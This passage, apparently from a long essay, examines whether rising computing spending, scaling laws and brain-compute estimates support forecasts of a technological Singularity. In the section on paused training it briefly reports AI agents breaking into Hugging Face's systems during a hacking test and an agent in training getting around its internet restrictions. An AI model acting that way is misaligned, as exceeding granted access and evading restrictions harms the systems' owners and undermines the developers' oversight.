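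A sudden stop in the next year or so still looks unlikely. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and both Alphabet and Amazon told investors to expect higher capital spending in 2027.

### Electricity, memory and late deliveries

More spending buys more computing only if enough chips and electricity are available. The largest AI data centres now need nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electricity demand at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. These rates amount to annual growth of 2.3-fold in electricity demand and 3.3-fold in computing power. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 per cent of the growth in computing power came from using more electricity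 and 30 per cent from getting more computing out of each unit of electricity.

We can roughly estimate AI's share of the world's electricity from OpenAI's data centres. At the end of 2025, they had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and, by Epoch AI's estimate, the computing power of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same ratio, the 16 million H100 equivalents then operating worldwide would have needed about 18 gigawatts. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so AI's share was about half of one per cent.

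If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and the work done per unit of electricity rises 40 per cent a year, the power needed grows 1.8-fold a year. Even if the world's electricity supply grew 3 per cent a year, AI would need a tenth of it during 2031 and all of it in 2035. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost approaching $7 trillion. The 1.8-fold trend passes 156 gigawatts in 2029.

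The price of electricity matters less than its availability. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that energy makes up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of training leading models, so doubling the price of power would not change the total much. But a large site needs a grid connection, permits and electrical equipment before it can run, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A developer that decides today to double its capacity will therefore have to wait until 2028 or later to use it.

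Announced projects suggest that growth at the largest sites will slow. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site, now under construction, should have 3.7 million by then, so the record will fall behind its trend unless another site reaches about 6 million.

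Memory is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this memory at 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Some of the increase is because each chip has more memory. But only three companies provide most of the world's supply, and the investment bank Jefferies, cited in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), says that shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices.

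Shortages can cancel out the gains from better chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much computing. Epoch's figure of 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year is based on purchases up to the end of 2025, so it does not include this rise. Late deliveries can also hold back spending. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in supplying capacity, while its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

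### What growth to 2030 would require

Epoch AI says that the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre power "appear set to continue through 2030". The size of the task becomes clearer if we carry training compute forward from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Five years of fivefold growth lead to a run of about 1.6 × 10^30 operations in mid-2030. Suppose that this run lasts nine months and its chips work at 40 per cent of their rated speed:

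- It would need the computing power of about 165 million H100s, eight times that of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.
- At the end of 2025, buyers paid about $11,000 on average for as much computing power as one H100 provides. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, the chips for this run, bought at the end of 2029, would cost about $380 billion, roughly half the four firms' entire capital spending in 2026.
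- If the work done per unit of electricity keeps doubling every two years, they would need about 40 gigawatts, more than the United Kingdom uses on average.

If the world's stock of AI chips also kept growing 2.5-fold a year, this one run would occupy about an eighth of it. The run is therefore possible if the supply trend holds, but that trend requires spending to rise by about 68 per cent a year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Four more years of growth at 68 per cent would bring it to about $8 trillion a year, or 5 to 6 per cent of world output.

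In its work on the largest developers, Epoch AI is more cautious than in its statement about 2030. It concludes that the growth of computing is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Both statements could hold if AI earns enough by the late 2020s to justify spending trillions of dollars a year, or if lenders believe that it will. Otherwise growth would have to slow before 2030. Even then, developers could train new models with the computing power they already had, and flat spending would keep adding to it for years.

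### Computing that developers choose not to use

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training for safety reasons, although they had the computing power to continue. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

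OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect the long-term growth of training compute. At a fivefold annual growth rate, it rises by only about 6 per cent in two weeks, and the chips can do other work in the meantime. The four firms' capital spending also reached a record in the quarter when the first pauses took place. A year-long pause would matter much more, leaving training compute at a fifth of its trend. Fitzgerald expects the four firms to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

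### An exponential that has to be paid for again

Growth that comes from spending is easier to reverse than growth that comes from engineering. Engineers still know how to make better chips after sales fall, but the chips already in use wear out or become obsolete. Google gives its servers a useful life of about six years. If buyers halved their spending from one year to the next, they would buy about a quarter less computing power, even though each chip would be better.

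Buyers will keep increasing their spending only while they and their lenders expect AI to earn the money back, and the spending turns into computing only as fast as suppliers can deliver memory, chips and power. In the hardware argument, the first two steps supply cheap and plentiful computing, which later produces able machines and faster progress. But Epoch AI estimates that computing can keep growing at its recent pace beyond the next few years only if AI is already making the economy grow much faster. Anyone who extends the present curve into the 2030s is therefore assuming part of what the argument was meant to prove.

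## How much ability more computing buys

Even if developers can keep paying for more computing, the hardware argument still has to show that more computing produces more ability. In 1993 Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind equal to a human's that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would take more than speed. He imagined a speeded-up dog's mind that gained no human insight, though he added that it might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first.

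Vinge's other doubt was "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", the logarithmic rule for software, though he did not offer it as his own forecast. Under that rule, going from 1 million units of computing to 10 million would bring the same improvement as going from 10 units to 100, but would take 100,000 times as much additional computing. Researchers have since collected measurements relevant to both doubts.

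### The scaling formula

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The model's error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a 5 per cent chance would have a loss of about 3, and one that always gave it a 22 per cent chance would have a loss of about 1.5.

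A scaling law is a fitted formula that links this loss to the computing, text and parameters used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When text was plentiful and the model was the best size for the budget, they found:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computing used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the computing. Training compute has recently doubled every 5.2 months, and at that pace 20 doublings take a little under nine years. A developer on a fixed budget, relying only on chips whose performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, would wait 34 years.

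These returns were poor but regular. The trend held while computing grew by a factor of about 100 million, and the design of the network hardly affected it. Making a network 40 times wider relative to its depth changed the loss by only a few per cent. A developer could therefore estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening, though they noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

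### Spending the same computing better

Kaplan's group also worked out how to divide additional computing between model size and training text. With ten times the computing, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule for every run, regardless of length. This made short runs look worse than they should have and distorted the comparison between adding text and enlarging the model.

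To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. This better division of computing between model size and training data raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, to 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher's.

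Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the formula a floor. Their original constants were wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published graph and fitted them again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.82 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no training can remove. For Chinchilla, the other two terms come to about 0.08 each, so its loss is 1.97. Under Kaplan's formula, a developer could halve that loss with a million times the computing, but under the corrected formula no amount of computing would be enough. Only the other two terms can shrink, and together they make up just 0.16 of the loss.

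That gap shrinks faster than Kaplan's exponent suggests. If a developer uses 100 times as much computing to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text, the gap falls from 0.16 to 0.07, though the total loss falls only from 1.97 to 1.89. The gap halves with every 49-fold increase in computing, which takes about two and a half years at fivefold annual growth.

The minimum loss does not by itself limit how capable a machine can become. To predict text as well as possible, a machine would have to anticipate the next line of a difficult proof or the result of an experiment, which takes more ability than most people have. But the formula contains no term for proofs or experiments, so we can't use it to calculate how much ability a machine would gain as the loss falls by its last few hundredths. The formula also requires more text as computing power grows. After five more years of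 growth at the recent pace, equal scaling would call for about 56 times as much text.

### Chess, Go, weather and proteins

Researchers can compare computing with results more directly in other kinds of program. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects decades of records from several fields and fits straight lines to performance against the logarithm of computing.

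| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation that computing accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |

In each row, as in Murphy's counterpoint, multiplying computing by the same factor brings the same gain each time. In chess, this is because the number of positions multiplies with each further move a program looks ahead. If each player has ten moves to choose from, a program has to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. In weather forecasting, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing.

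The results for proteins are shaky because only five of about 200 publications contained enough information to estimate the computing used. More broadly, computing and methods improved over the same years, so a simple fit attributes the gains from both to computing. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use the extra power. They argue that computing does cause the gains, because engineers test its effect before buying and owners have spent hundreds of millions of dollars based on those tests. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it does not show how much of the trend is due to computing.

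Chess shows how much methods can matter. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later with a supercomputer. Faster hardware also helps, since old chess programs play much better on modern machines.

A linear rise in chess rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Ten times the computing adds about 242 points, and a player with that advantage should win about 80 per cent of the points in a match, or four for every one the opponent wins. A thousand times the computing raises the ratio to about 65 to one, so an opponent who stayed at the old level would lose almost every game.

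### A straight line and a runaway curve

The same thing happens with the two best-known measures of general progress in AI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. It rose from about 126 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has grown exponentially. In METR's table of January 2026, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and others later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

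The two measures agree better than they seem to. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test follows this curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Each test has its own difficulty and its own steepness, *a*. METR fits a similar curve to a model's chance of completing a task, but measures difficulty as the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. So if ability rises linearly, the length of the tasks that models have a 50% chance of completing rises exponentially.

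We can check this roughly with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between them, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or about six doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about four index points. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every three and a half months, which is close to the rate METR and others found.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure, and neither shape alone shows whether a Singularity is approaching. Points on Epoch AI's index have no natural size, so Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A nonlinear rescaling would turn the straight line into a curve. The index also doesn't mark the level of human ability.

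Hours of human work mean more to an employer than index points do, but most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, while everyday work is often less tidy. The best models have also reached 16 hours, the most that those tasks can reliably measure. And a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many jobs.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that shows how much the success rate matters. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. It will finish half of all 69-step tasks and 80 per cent of 22-step tasks. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5 per cent, both lengths double. Repeated modest reductions in error can therefore produce exponential growth in the time horizon, even if each reduction takes far more computing than the last.

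### Answering for longer

Scaling laws describe the computing used in training. Developers can also use more computing when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. This is much closer to speeding up Vinge's dog, because the model stays the same and only gets more time.

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

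1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a task has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in a million, a hundred attempts will produce a success only about once in 10,000 times, and if it is zero, they never will. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), extra sampling mostly repeats failures when a model is too weak for the task. Even when an attempt succeeds, somebody has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

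In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested this on school competition mathematics with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Where the model already had some success, extra computing while answering could make it outperform a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, the extra computing helped very little, and more training worked better. That supports Vinge, though the model is now old.

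Newer models give more varied results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave recent models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain compared with the largest budget that testers normally allow. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Tokens allowed | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
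|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

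The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models, and the TerminalBench rate comes from an increase of just over a third. Still, the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large for chance to explain. In medicine, using more than 600 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement.

The results also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each attempt was correct, but only 9 when they did not. A scientist working on an open problem gets such feedback only where an experiment or a formal proof can provide it.

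Accuracy levels off in other tests too. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that 19 open models improved quickly as the computing used to answer questions grew exponentially, then reached a plateau, which came later on harder tests. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how well AI systems forecast them, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose, but the highest setting did no better than the one below it.

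The plateau usually moves because of a new model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving as their budgets grew. The later models solved problems that the earlier ones had never solved, and solved them more reliably, though not always with fewer tokens. This resembles Vinge's bracketed exception, in which someone rewires the dog before running it faster. The rewiring also takes computing, because developers have to train each new model.

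### Ceilings that depend on the method

Part of that rewiring now happens through reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find out how far it can go. For a given model and set of problems, the share of answers that were correct followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing:

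R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times M gives 91 per cent of the possible gain and a hundred times M gives 99 per cent, so computing beyond that adds almost nothing.

The ceiling depended on the method, and a small fix could raise it. The chips that generated practice answers and the chips that trained the model rounded numbers slightly differently, so they calculated different probabilities for the same word. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who kept the old method and bought a thousand times more chips would have stayed below 0.52. Larger models also had higher ceilings.

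Khatri and colleagues closely predicted the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half. It is doubtful that anyone can predict much further ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a plain logarithmic line, in which every doubling of computing adds the same amount. Both fit the measurements almost perfectly. Forecasts held up well to about twice the computing in mathematics, but were less reliable in coding and planning. The line must bend somewhere, since no model can get more than 100 per cent of its answers right, but the bend usually lies beyond the computing most researchers can afford. This makes the ceiling hard to find, as it is in early chip data.

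### How much comes from better methods

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. They based the estimate on more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They concluded that growth in computing had nevertheless contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

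If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, "effective" computing grows fifteenfold, doubling about every three months. At that rate, each tenfold increase in effective computing has come with about 12 points on the Capabilities Index, as expected from Murphy's counterpoint. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has grown almost in proportion to effective computing. This match is suggestive at best, because any two exponential trends can be lined up in this way, whether or not one causes the other.

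The sum also treats better methods as separate from computing, which they may not be. Ho's estimates put the improvement from better methods at about 22,000-fold over the period. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind it by removing well-known ones from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. Those inventions accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Others they found in the literature added a further factor of less than ten, for a total of less than a hundredfold.

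Most of the missing gain came from switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage as well as transformers but did worse on later ones. Gundlach's group found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing, because its loss falls with a steeper exponent.

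Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, and that the two are equal at one unit of computing. With 1,000 units, the new method does as well as the old one would with about 4,000, a fourfold gain. With a billion units, the gain is 63-fold, even though the new method itself hasn't changed. Someone who measured efficiency only at the largest scale would record rapid progress in algorithms, although much of it came from using more computing.

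With gains of this kind included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain an improvement of about 6,900-fold at the largest scale. Progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed. If this is right, a halt in the growth of computing would also slow the measured progress in algorithms. The benefit of more computing also depends on algorithms, because a developer who had kept using LSTMs would have got much less from the same chips.

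GPT-5 shows that ability can rise for a while without more training computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained it with less computing than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI spending more on reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, instead of training a still larger model on text, because the same amount of computing then produced more improvement in those later stages. Epoch expected the next generation to use more computing again, once that advantage had narrowed.

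A forecaster who judged ability by training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than its predecessor. Its success is weak evidence that computing power has stopped mattering, because GPT-5 can use a great deal of it to reason before answering, and OpenAI's researchers needed it for the experiments that led to better training methods.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for relying on computing is "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first but held back progress in the long run. General methods that could use ever more computing then overtook the hand-built ones. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and named search and learning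 as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing grows.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity had only moved into the design of the networks. Networks that recognize images work well partly because their designers built in the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also objected that such systems need enormous sets of examples, which people have to collect and often label, and that Moore's law was slowing.

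Much of the later evidence fits both writers' views. Kaplan's finding that a network's proportions hardly matter supports Sutton, as does the transformer, a fairly general design whose advantage grows with computing power. Khatri and colleagues invoke his lesson when they warn that a method which looks best in small experiments can turn out worse in large ones. But people had to invent the transformer, correct the balance between text and parameters, and notice the rounding error. Sutton's essay is about which ideas to look for, and does not imply that a developer with enough chips can do without ideas.

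Language models are an awkward example for Sutton's side, as he has pointed out, because they learn from a vast store of written human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that such models were the right way to reach intelligence and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sutton's lesson also depends on computing getting steadily cheaper, which he gave as the ultimate reason why general methods win. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing would do well to build in whatever human knowledge helps, and that effort is wasted only if much more computing soon becomes available. If growth in spending slows and chips improve by only about 50% a year, shortcuts based on human knowledge will stay useful for longer.

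## Forecasts that took their dates from hardware

Neither scaling laws nor test scores show how much computing a machine as able as a person would need. Forecasters who wanted a date took the amount from the brain. They estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, extended the price-performance curve until a cheap computer could do as many, and dated machine intelligence from there. The calculation is short:

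years to wait = d × log₂(B/P)

B is the brain's speed, P is the speed that $1,000 buys today, and d is the doubling time of price-performance. Because the date depends on the logarithm of B, a thousandfold error in B moves it by only ten doublings, or about 20 years if price-performance doubles every two years.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, held that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence came from robot vision. He recounts in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that a computer running 1 million instructions a second could track a white line, one running 10 million could follow complex patches of grey, and one running 100 million could follow a road.

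### Estimates of the brain's speed

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because he thought he knew what it did. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

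Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, so a much higher or lower estimate could have passed the same check.

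Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he first got 10^12 by counting switching operations, then 10^13 by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. He reached 10^14 when he scaled by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. If computing power doubled every two years, a hundredfold increase should have delayed his date by 13 years. But computing costs had begun to fall faster, and his date for a cheap machine with the brain's power stayed close to 2030.

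In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection.

The most thorough estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

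His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, sets out the arithmetic he trusted most. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Carlsmith thought the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations a second is at least 200 times Carlsmith's firing rate. With a rate of one a second, Kurzweil's method would have given 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate.

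Moravec's method can also give far higher numbers. Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The estimate for the retina can then be scaled up to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, and the choice changes the result by up to a factor of a thousand. Starting from the neural networks gives between 10^16 and 10^20 operations a second for the whole brain.

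The underlying disagreement is about how much biological detail matters. According to Carlsmith, some experts start from simple models of neurons and ask for evidence that anything more is needed, while others assume that all the biological complexity matters until someone shows otherwise. Participants in the 1992 workshop that Vinge described were divided on the same question. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick put the difference at a factor of a million, which adds about 40 years to the forecast.

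Physics sets a rough upper limit on how many operations the brain can perform. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith thought the computing power needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed such limits, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

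Even a correct count would show only how much computing is enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many a new one needs. That many would work, but a better design might need far fewer.

### What $1,000 buys

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its average price at the end of 2025 was about $11,000, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations a second. The last column below assumes that price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

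| Brain estimate | Operations a second | Cost in AI chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10^13 | $110 | about 2020 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | $11,000 | 2031 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $220,000 | 2039 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10^17 | $1.1 million | 2043 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | $11 billion | 2065 |

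Moravec predicted in 1998 that $1,000 machines would reach his figure in the 2020s, and on this measure he was right. In *Rise of the Robots*, he mentions a $1,600 laptop that executed more than 500 million instructions a second, or about 300 million per $1,000. Operations per dollar rose about 290,000-fold between that 1999 laptop and the AI chips of late 2025, doubling roughly every 17 months.

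The comparison favors Moravec because it treats a laptop's general-purpose instructions as equivalent to short multiplications, which a chip can do quickly only in bulk. It also uses the chip's rated speed and ignores memory. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much in the chips' own memory would take 1,250 of them and cost about $14 million. Moravec expected speed and memory to grow together, as they had throughout the history of computing, but the speed of AI chips has grown much faster than their memory.

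### The dates Broderick collected

In "Tearing Toward the Spike", Broderick gathered forecasts from several people who expected a Singularity or the technology for one. Some gave a date only for the machine, which implies that the hardware would be ready by then. The table marks those forecasts.

| Forecaster | Hardware claim | What happened | Ability claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
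| Peter Cochrane, British Telecom | Enough for a human-level machine by 2016 (implied) | Supercomputers passed 10^15 by 2010 | Human-level machine by 2016 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Enough for a superhuman machine by 2020 (implied) | As above | Superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 | Missed |
| Ralph Merkle, nanotechnology researcher | Nanoassemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, by 2020 | Missed | None | Not applicable |
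| Ray Kurzweil | $1,000 computer equal to a brain by 2019 | Missed by a factor of about 2,000 | Human-level machine by 2029 | Open |
| Vernor Vinge | Enough for a superhuman machine by 2030 (implied) | Supercomputers passed 10^15 by 2010 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Hans Moravec | $1,000 computer at 10^14 in the 2020s | Roughly met by AI chips | Human-level machine by about 2039 | Open |

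Both of the ability dates that have passed were wrong, and so was a more exact prediction. In the 1995 talk that Broderick describes, Vinge said that some enthusiasts had formed a "2014 Club" and expected the Singularity on 13 May 2014. Yudkowsky's range depended less on hardware than the others, because he had just helped found an institute that planned to write the program itself.

Vinge kept his range in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a conference talk. He observed that computers had reached petaflops, or 10^15 operations a second, and that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection. Moravec's date for the machines was less firm than his date for the chips. It was 2039 in Broderick's list but 2050 in *Rise of the Robots*.

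The best AI models run in data centres, where many users share the same chips, so no user has to own a brain's worth of hardware. If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, it will therefore not be because $1,000 computers reached his estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. But companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a model, because they can run as many copies of it as they have chips for.

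### Better than denial, but no mind

These forecasts look better when compared with the view that hardware was irrelevant. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, wrote in many essays that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec was then working on a machine that did about a million operations a second. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needs about 350 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), which would have taken that machine about four days. A program of equal ability that needs far fewer operations might exist, but nobody has found one.

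According to Broderick, the physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose thought real intelligence depends on undiscovered physics in living neurons, so no ordinary computer could ever achieve it. Vinge replied that if the effect is physical, engineers can eventually learn to use it, though that might take extra decades. Ordinary chips now run programs that write working software and solve advanced mathematics problems. This is more than sceptics like Penrose would have led anyone to expect, though it leaves open whether such programs understand anything.

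The record gives much less support to the idea that fast enough hardware is sufficient to produce intelligence. Supercomputers passed Carlsmith's central estimate by 2010, and by 2020 Fugaku, a Japanese machine that cost about $1 billion, exceeded it 400 times over. None of these machines became intelligent, because nobody had a program that would make them so.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating them would take only about 300 million operations a second, even at a million per neuron, the most that Carlsmith allows in his main range. One H100 can do over three million times that. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and researchers still lacked good measurements of what each neuron does with the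 signals it receives.

### The cost of training

Modern AI developers get around this ignorance by training, which uses computing and data to produce programs that nobody knows how to write. Training takes far more computing than running the resulting program. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A computer just fast enough to classify one picture a second would have needed about 32 years to train the network.

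In 1998, Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the robots' own, then copy the results into each machine. AI companies now work in much the same way, but Moravec based his estimate of when intelligent machines would arrive on the price of the robot's computer and did not include the factory's.

### Biological anchors

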